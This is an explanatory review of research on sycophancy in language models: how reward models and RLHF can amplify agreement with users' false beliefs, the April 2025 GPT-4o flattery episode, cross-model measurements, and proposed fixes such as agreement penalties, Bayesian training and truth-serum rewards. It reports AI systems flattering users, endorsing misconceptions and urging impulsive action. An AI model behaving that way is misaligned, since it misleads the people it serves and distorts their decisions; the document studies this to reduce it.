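Users are often right, so a reward model can learn from justified agreement that agreeing goes with good answers. It may then also reward agreement with claims it can't check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the comparisons without training a model on them.

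Raters can also fail to spot the better answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. They made the endorsements unusually persuasive by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these endorsements higher than bare corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also favoured the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging someone else's mistake, so they had no view of their own to defend. They also had no internet access, and many probably found the wrong answer convincing.

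### When training increases agreement

A preference for agreement among raters doesn't guarantee a more sycophantic model, because raters also reward accuracy and the two can pull in opposite directions. Shapira and colleagues worked out which wins. (This is Itai Shapira, not the Shapira whose team compared how well base and aligned models predict people.)

They start from the formula for ideal RLHF, which weights each of the starting model's answers by exp(η · r). (The paper writes β for η.) Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses it and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

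change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, exp(η · r)) / average of exp(η · r)

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting model's answers. Agreement with the false belief therefore rises exactly when it covaries positively with the weight exp(η · r). In other words, the answers that endorse the belief must have a higher average weight than the others.

The simplest case is a constant gap, in which every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. If the starting model endorses the belief with probability p, the tuned model does so with probability

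p · exp(η) / (p · exp(η) + 1 − p)

| Endorses the false belief before RLHF | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% of the time | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |

The same flaw in the reward does much less damage to a model that almost never endorsed the belief before training. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is largely safe from this effect. That holds for mild training, but stronger training can overcome the model's confidence. At η = 5, even the model that initially endorsed the belief 1% of the time endorses it most of the time.

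The starting probability also depends on more than the model's knowledge, because it describes how the model responds after the user has stated the belief, which can differ from how it answers a neutral question. The assistants that accepted the wrong poet could identify the right one. For such a model, p could be high, and RLHF would then have a lot of agreement to amplify. Teaching a model more facts would help only if the model also used them when a user was mistaken.

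Weak preferences can have large effects in this formula. If the more agreeable answer wins 59% of comparisons, a reward model with β = 1 learns a reward gap of about 0.36 between the two answers. If the same gap applied when the user's belief is false, a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree 26% of the time with η = 1 and 90% with η = 10. Real training may not go that far, but the calculation shows why finding only a modest bias in the comparisons doesn't settle the question in RLHF's favour.

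### From raters' bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues next trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create the gap. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, then average over all the pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward of the endorsing answers minus that of the correcting answers.

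When η is small, the sign of this mean gap determines whether agreement rises or falls. A simple count of wins can give the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of the endorsing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so training with a very small η reduces agreement.

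Stronger training reverses this because it can drop the few terrible endorsements and favour the many that raters liked. At η = 1, a model that began at 20% would rise to about 25%. Trainers who find less sycophancy after a short run therefore can't assume that a longer run will reduce it further.

Raters may prefer agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief has the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, because its visitors vote on answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Sharma's crowdworkers sometimes preferred answers that endorsed other people's mistakes.

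### Choosing among several answers

The same problem can arise without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method:

change in the share of endorsing answers = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is an answer's reward rank, the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Only the order of the scores matters. If every endorsing answer outranks every correcting one, by any margin, the system returns an endorsement whenever the model writes at least one. If 20% of the model's answers endorse a false belief, the system would endorse it 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. If only 1% do, the system would endorse it 4% of the time with four samples and 15% with sixteen.

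To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, the team used prompts in which a user asks a factual question and states a mistaken belief about the answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all the answers.

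Answers endorsing the user's claim had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, while corrections scored higher on the rest. The split was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The score gaps may partly reflect style, as the paper acknowledges, because an instruction to support the user can make an answer warmer and more assertive as well as wrong.

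The team then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's answers. As N grew, agreement with the user rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored it higher and fell on the others. The theory predicts this, but a reward model that gives higher scores to agreeing answers from one model would almost certainly do the same with another's. A more informative result is that the RLHF version of the model agreed with mistaken users more often than the instruction-tuned version did.

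Sharma and colleagues found that whether Claude 2 became more or less sycophantic depended on the kind of sycophancy and the training or selection method. When they used its reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to agree with an answer the user had suggested or to accept a poem's attribution to the wrong poet. During reinforcement learning with the same reward model, the model became more likely to accept the wrong poet and to bias its feedback toward the user's views. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

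### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a small correction to the reward. Whenever an answer endorses a false belief, training subtracts a penalty λ from its score. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = (1/η) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(η · r) for endorsing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is necessary. With a constant gap of 1, λ is also 1, which cancels the gap exactly. The paper proves that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is the closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced.

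The model that began at 20% would therefore stay at 20%. Lowering that figure would require a larger penalty, which the proof doesn't cover. The method also requires a way to detect agreement and to identify false beliefs. A system that could reliably identify false beliefs could reward correct answers directly. If the method mistakenly penalised agreement with true beliefs, it would teach the model to contradict people who were right.

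The team did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

Shapira and colleagues also see their results as support for using feedback from rules or AI models instead of people. But AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria still rewarded it, including one for supportiveness that gave credit to answers that validated the user's views.

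The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with 20 pairs of these criteria, one version emphasising a value and the other its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% under neutral criteria. The gap was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and grew throughout training. However, the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When values were picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

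### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a reward going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thinks an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

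Giving the thumbs signal more weight can make training favour endorsing the user over correcting them, even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an endorsement, while the thumbs signal scores the endorsement two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the combined reward favours the correction by 0.7 points, but if it has half the weight, the combined reward favours the endorsement by 0.5 points.

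The thumbs ratings also come from people judging answers to their own messages, which is where Shapira's team expects the most bias. But the company called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no results from removing one change at a time.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the positive results. Those results partly measured approval, so a model trained to win approval was likely to pass. OpenAI promised in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its training and system prompts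 to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Assistants now differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,300 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with doubtful claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. Because the messages were deliberately difficult, these rates don't measure how often the models agree inappropriately in everyday use.

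The models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who welcomed it. Adding a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had observed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

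### How much comes from earlier training

Some researchers argue that RLHF gets too much of the blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each published stage of training. It measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it shared the user's opinion in Perez's questions, and how often it flattered or avoided confronting people who wanted advice.

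| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
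| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids confrontation | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, and the average change was close to zero. Flattery rose sharply between the base model and the end of instruction tuning in every family. The largest later increase came from RLVR, which raised Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, although that stage does not use raters' approval.

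Yang and colleagues stress that the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned models. That figure understates how much preference tuning sometimes contributed. On the opinion test, where a model with no bias would score 50%, Tülu 3's base model scored 72.1%. Its score had risen 19.9 points by the end of preference tuning, and preference tuning accounted for 7.2 of those points, or more than a third.

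The team also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a pattern of activity inside each model that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. The pattern was about as strong in the instruction data as in the preference data, and the instruction data contained 7 to 43 times as many examples. But preference tuning trains a model on the contrast between two answers, and in all three model families the pattern was stronger in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, so preference tuning would tend to reinforce it.

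Camila Blank and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same Olmo 3 release in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They report that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and then stayed stable through RLVR. They traced much of the increase to comparisons in which one model had written the preferred answers and another the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference tuning can therefore pass on sycophancy even if no rater ever chose an answer because it was flattering.

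Part of the disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a model's preferred answer led the alternative, and how much a user's suggestion reduced that lead. If the lead is 2 on a logarithmic scale and the suggestion reduces it by 3, the model changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 6, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, even though the model gives the user's claim just as much weight.

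Tuning increased these leads, as the earlier results on confidence suggested, so tuned models often looked less sycophantic when the claim came with the question. By the more careful measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's, and tuning mostly preserved that order.

The results were different when the user objected in conversation without giving a reason. The base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every tuned model gave up more correct answers than its base did at the same level of certainty. In Tülu 3, this behaviour was strongest after instruction tuning, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. The base models in Yang's study abandoned correct answers much more often, but the objections in that study escalated to include arguments and citations, which a base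 model may treat as evidence.

These studies show that instruction tuning can make a small model sycophantic before any preference tuning, but they provide less evidence about the effect of human approval. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tülu 3, and the Olmo 3 comparisons that Blank's team examined also came from AI judgments or from pairing two models' outputs. All three model families that Yang and colleagues studied used DPO or a related method instead of RLHF with a separate reward model. AI models had also written much of the instruction data, and human raters may have shaped those models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this influence.

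The evidence that human feedback adds to sycophancy comes from Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the RLHF model in Shapira's experiments and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. None of these separates the effect of raters' preference for agreement from the effects of everything else in the reward. A direct test would train two copies of the same instruction-tuned model on human comparisons, one using the comparisons as collected and the other using a set balanced so that answers agreeing with false claims win no more often than they lose.

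## When agreeing with the user is an error of reasoning

A model can rationally change its answer because the user disagrees. The user may know something the model doesn't, so the user's opinion can be evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the response. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7. A user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says the answer is B. The chance of the user saying this is 0.4 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right, so the model should lower its probability for A to

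(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The model should still answer A, but its confidence should fall from 0.7 to 0.61. If its confidence falls to 0.4 and it switches to B, 0.09 of the drop is warranted and the other 0.21 is error. If the user is right only half the time, their opinion carries no information and the model's confidence shouldn't change. A fall to 0.4 would be about right for a user who is right 78% of the time.

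This calculation also assumes that the opinion is new. A user who repeats an objection usually adds no new evidence. If a model treated one user's opinion, stated three times, as the opinions of three independent users, its confidence would fall to 0.41.

Tests that only count changed answers can't separate warranted changes from excessive ones. If a model is 55% sure of A and the same user says B, the model should switch, even if A turns out to be right.

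### Checking a model against its own probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two without needing to know the right answer. They asked models how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate from the first three answers what the last should be.

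For example, a model might estimate that a negotiation has a 50% chance of ending in a deal, and that a certain concession occurs in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 20% of those that fail. Given that the concession occurred, the model should put the chance of a deal at 75%. If it gives 85%, it has over-updated by 10 percentage points.

The team asked for this last probability in three ways. One version of the prompt contained no opinion, one said that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and one said that the user believed it. The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds between versions. Comparing the named-person and user versions is the most useful because only the source of the opinion changes. The normative measure is how much the opinion changes the model's typical distance (the root mean square error) from the Bayesian target.

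The three tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the first two. The table gives the descriptive results when models stated each probability once.

| Model | Shift towards a named person's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
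| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the named person's, but the amounts differed greatly between models. Starting from 50%, a shift of 1.16 in log-odds takes a model to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 takes it to 52%. GPT-4o mini moved almost as far for the named person as for the user, so most of its movement had little to do with pleasing the user.

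The user's opinion increased a model's Bayesian error if the model had already over-updated on the evidence, and usually reduced it if the model had under-updated. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first case and fell by 0.104 in the second, so its overall error hardly changed. Atwell and colleagues don't count the reduction as better reasoning, because the model gets closer to the correct answer for the wrong reason.

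The first half of this finding is partly true by definition. The team looked at cases in which the opinion raised a probability, and raising a probability that is already too high moves it further from its target. The second half is more informative, because a push in the right direction could have overshot. The models were also far from Bayesian before the user gave an opinion. Their typical errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, and the opinion added at most 0.06 overall.

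A more serious problem is that the Bayesian target accounts for the evidence but not the opinion. If a model starts on target at 0.7 and correctly moves to 0.61 in response to the opinion, its error under the normative measure would rise by 0.09. The descriptive measure avoids this problem only if the user and the named person are equally likely to be right. That assumption seems reasonable for a moral question, but less so if the user took part in the negotiation, for example.

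### Calibration, BayesSFT and BayesDPO

Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. The first, post-hoc calibration, adjusts a model's initial probabilities to match how often such outcomes occur. Adjusting only the initial probabilities increased the mismatch with Bayes' rule, because the later probabilities still reflected the old starting point. They then multiplied the odds after the evidence by the same factor that calibration had applied to the initial odds. This reduced the error, whether or not the prompt included an opinion.

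However, calibration doesn't change how a model weighs evidence. Suppose a model starts at 60% and is given evidence that should double the odds. It should move to 75%, but it moves to 90%. If calibration raises the starting point to 80%, the correct answer becomes 89% and the model's answer becomes 96%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 7, but the model's odds are still three times too high. Calibration also barely changed the shift towards the user. For Llama 3.2 3B, the full shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.551 before calibration and 0.545 after.

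The second repair is further training, which the team tested on Llama 3.2 1B. For BayesSFT, they picked the 600 cases in which the model's answers to prompts without an opinion came closest to Bayes' rule. They then trained the model to give those answers in all three versions of the prompt. For BayesDPO, they showed the model two possible probabilities and treated the one closer to the Bayesian target as preferred, so a formula replaced the rater used in ordinary preference tuning.

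Both methods significantly reduced Bayesian error. The extra shift towards an opinion when it was the user's rather than a named person's fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. But much of the drop with BayesSFT came from the model deferring more to other people, since it now moved by 0.66 towards a named person's opinion, which it had previously ignored. With five answers sampled per question, the full shift between prompts with no opinion and prompts with the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77 with BayesSFT and fell to 0.34 with BayesDPO.

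BayesSFT trains a model to give the same answer regardless of what the user thinks. By the calculation at the start, this is right only for users who do no better than chance.

### Deference to users and to textbooks

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is one case of a broader tendency to accept what the prompt contains. By in-context updating, they mean that a model revises its answer in light of information it receives during a conversation. This is usually useful, for instance when a search result corrects an outdated fact.

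Researchers gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They added a claim to each question that a particular wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it came from the user. An unsupported claim from the user had more effect than one from an unnamed acquaintance.

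The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a more trustworthy source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers tended to switch to the source's. A model that simply agreed with the user would have switched to the user's answer.

In another test, the team told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. In separate checks, the team tested whether the models understood who would see the answer and could act on this when it mattered.

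This result shows that the models defer even without an audience, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause. Training that rewards agreement could create a habit that persists even then. All four models had already been preference-tuned, so the experiment can't show how they behaved before. Yao and colleagues found that base models also give weight to claims in the prompt, which fits the idea that tuning builds on an existing tendency.

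Reducing a model's deference to users may also reduce its deference to good sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source suggested the right one. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many corrections.

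Sonnet 5's 98% isn't ideal either, because the credible source was wrong in the other half of the questions. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be correct. By that standard, accepting a textbook's wrong answer can be reasonable. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less responsive to credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

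To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the team examined the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in to users and least to ordinary answers, and set them to zero. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and scores on general tests mostly stayed close to the originals.

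The next table shows how far, in log-odds, the user's wrong claim and the source's correct claim each moved each model towards the claimed answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the intervention weakened useful corrections by 53% and deference to users' errors by 35%. In Qwen, it weakened corrections by 25% and deference by 42%. Both models lost some of their ability to learn from good sources, although the team had not used such sources to choose the weights. When the team selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before.

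An overlap of a third is well below the 70% to 85% that Shapira and colleagues got by repeating the original selection with different random seeds. The two behaviours therefore seem to share only part of a mechanism, so it may be possible to train a model to resist weak claims and still accept strong ones. Shapira and colleagues recommend testing both behaviours whenever someone claims to have reduced sycophancy. They found no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validating a user's moral views, so these may have other causes.

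### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Another approach is to reward honest answers without checking whether they are true. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, base their reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for collecting opinions that nobody can verify. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted.

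The method relies on people treating their own view as a clue to what others think. Someone who enjoyed a film will usually expect more people to have enjoyed it than someone who was bored would. Each respondent should therefore expect others to underestimate how common the respondent's own view is, which makes an honest answer the best choice.

In the new method, the respondents are 64 responses that one model writes to the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated a view. Each response includes an answer and a predicted percentage for "true". The first part of its score is

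ln(share of responses giving that answer / share the group predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric average. If 60% of the responses say "true" and all of them predicted 50%, each "true" earns 0.18 and each "false" earns −0.22. The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO then compares the 64 scores and makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

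If the model often repeats the user's view and its predictions account for this, repeating that view isn't surprising. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group of responses, a sycophantic answer then scores lower on average than an honest one. Their proof treats each response as a strategic agent with a private opinion and shared background beliefs. It assumes that each response's opinion provides information about the others' opinions, that a response either reports its own opinion or copies the user's, and that the probability of copying doesn't depend on the response's own opinion.

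These are strong assumptions about 64 samples from one network. Even if they hold, the proof doesn't show that training will reduce sycophancy. A group that always reported the opposite of its opinion would score as well as an honest one. A unanimous group whose members all predict unanimity receives no reward, so training has no signal to change its answers.

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B and 1,000 questions, with 100 held back for testing. After training, the share of answers that changed when a user stated a view fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's view in the prompt rose from 80% to 93%, but accuracy without it fell by 2 points. The share of changed answers counts every change as sycophancy, including a change from a wrong answer to the right one, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence of improvement.

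The same training helped other models much less on this test. In Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, the share of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points. In Phi-3-mini it fell by 9 points, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of that model to keep. In longer conversations, all five models held their position for more turns, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

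It is also unclear why the method works when it does. The theory doesn't explain why rewarding only the predictions, and ignoring the answers, still reduced the share of changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. With only the first part of the reward, the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to everything. A related scoring rule that requires no predictions also worked, but two versions of another rule, which reward matching a peer, did not. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers matters most, but they ran each experiment only once.

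When correct answers were available, supervised training on examples that pair them with users' opinions did at least as well as the truth serum and used about an eightieth of the computing power. After this training, only 1% of answers changed in response to the user's opinion. The truth serum is meant for questions without known correct answers, but the researchers tested its accuracy only on questions that had them. It also rewards a model for reporting its own view, right or wrong, so a model that commits the conjunction fallacy even when the user has not suggested it could go on doing so.

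### What happens to the user's beliefs

An assistant can make a person's decision worse even when everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this first for an imaginary user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user forms a hypothesis, tells the assistant about it and asks for more evidence. If the assistant draws its examples from the world as it is, the user's beliefs approach the truth. If a sycophantic assistant instead picks examples that fit the hypothesis, a user who doesn't realise this becomes more certain of the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

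Suppose a user is looking for the rule behind some sets of three numbers, and two rules seem equally likely to them: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". The second rule is correct, and a tenth of the sets that follow it also go up by two. The user guesses the first rule, and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as an example. The user's probability for the wrong rule rises from 50% to 91%, and a second such example raises it to 99%.

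The user's arithmetic is correct, but the assistant would have picked examples like these under either rule, so they give no evidence about which rule is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users and their guesses, the probability of each hypothesis does not change during the conversation. Individual users become more certain without the group getting any closer to the truth.

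In one experiment, 557 people did a task devised by Peter Wason, the psychologist behind the card puzzle. They saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then did the same for two more sets of numbers from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

| How GPT-5.1 chose the sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
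| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Random sets led to five times as many discoveries of the rule. They also greatly lowered people's confidence, which was appropriate because about 70% of that group still had the wrong rule. More people in that group left without giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), so the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. Discovery rates did not differ statistically significantly between people whose guesses were confirmed and those whose guesses were contradicted.

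Among participants who used a fifth version of the chatbot, which was told to praise them and agree with them, 11.8% found the rule. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The choice of examples mattered more, and an ordinary sycophancy test could easily miss its effect, because GPT-5.1 could reinforce a wrong guess using only examples that followed the true rule.

Batista and Griffiths mention RLHF as one possible cause of this behaviour, but their experiment doesn't show that it is. They also suggest that the model may take a request for help as a request to confirm the guess. Raters may not catch the problem. In earlier research by Steve Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, yet the same people rated the sycophantic answers as better.

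Researchers therefore have to measure the quality of a person's decision separately from the quality of the model's answer. Even a perfectly Bayesian model can mislead a user. In the first example, the model's own evidence gave A a probability of 0.7, and the user's opinion correctly lowered it to 0.61. If the model reports 0.61 and the user takes this as an independent second opinion, the user will count their own view twice and end up at 0.51. To help this user reach 0.61, the model should report the 0.7 it had before hearing the user's view, or explain that its figure already includes that view.

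## Rewarding correct answers instead of approval

In the Linda example, the reward model learned whatever most raters preferred, so it could reward an answer that violated the rules of probability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a program to check the final answer, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets no reward.

Rewarding correct answers instead of approval can leave the rest of the training much the same. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, survey more than 250 papers and conclude that methods that train on human feedback, AI feedback or checked answers differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the structure of the algorithm. They think RLHF works well for broad qualities such as helpfulness but suits reasoning poorly, because an answer can read smoothly even when its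 steps are inconsistent.

### One update of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular algorithm for this training. In the urn problem, the ticket gives a 30% chance of drawing red and winning $100, so a model told to win as much money as possible on average should prefer it to a certain $20. The program gives an answer 1 if the model chooses the ticket and 0 if it chooses the $20.

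The model writes eight answers to this question. Suppose two correctly take the ticket and six take the money. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Researchers call these differences advantages. Training then makes every token in the two right answers more likely, in proportion to 0.75, and every token in the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Once the model gets six out of eight right, the advantages become 0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one, so training adjusts the model more strongly for each wrong answer than for each right one.

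The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.43 here, giving 1.73 and −0.58. Some later versions skip this step. Trainers also limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and usually penalize the model for drifting from the starting model, as in RLHF.

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that takes the ticket once in a hundred tries would give at least one right answer in only about 8% of its groups. GRPO therefore works best on tasks the model already gets right some of the time, as we would expect if the elicitation view is right.

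The reward also applies to the whole answer, so one that multiplies 30% by $100 and takes the ticket gets the same advantage, 0.75, as one that takes the ticket because red is a lucky colour. A score of 1 or 0 doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt either, which is one way RLVR can leave it overconfident.

### Which decisions have an answer to check

The urn question has a correct answer only because the instructions state a goal. Without a stated goal, the choice between $20 and the ticket is a matter of preference, and a program that marked choosing the $20 as wrong would train the model to take more risk. Problems that supply all the numbers for Bayes' rule also have correct answers, as do games in which a simulator can calculate the reward for each move.

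The question of whether to report a colleague's fraud has no such answer. A developer could write a rule that says "always report it" and reward the model for following it, but the reward would then measure agreement with the developer.

Consistency falls somewhere between the two. A program can detect that someone's choices contradict one another without knowing what they should want, as revealed-preference tests do. But the usual reward scores one answer to one question, and it takes at least two questions to detect a certainty effect. A trainer could reward consistent pairs of answers, though none of the experiments below did.

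Even with a stated goal, training is slower and noisier when the program scores the result of a decision instead of the decision itself. Suppose the reward in the urn problem is the money won, and four of the eight answers take the ticket. In 24% of such groups, all four tickets lose, and the update pushes the model towards the $20. Over many groups, the updates still push it towards the ticket, which is the correct choice.

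### Learning to explore

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on results of this kind, using a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit. The model sees 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and can press 50 times. Each button gives random rewards around its own average. To get the most reward, the model has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then stick with it.

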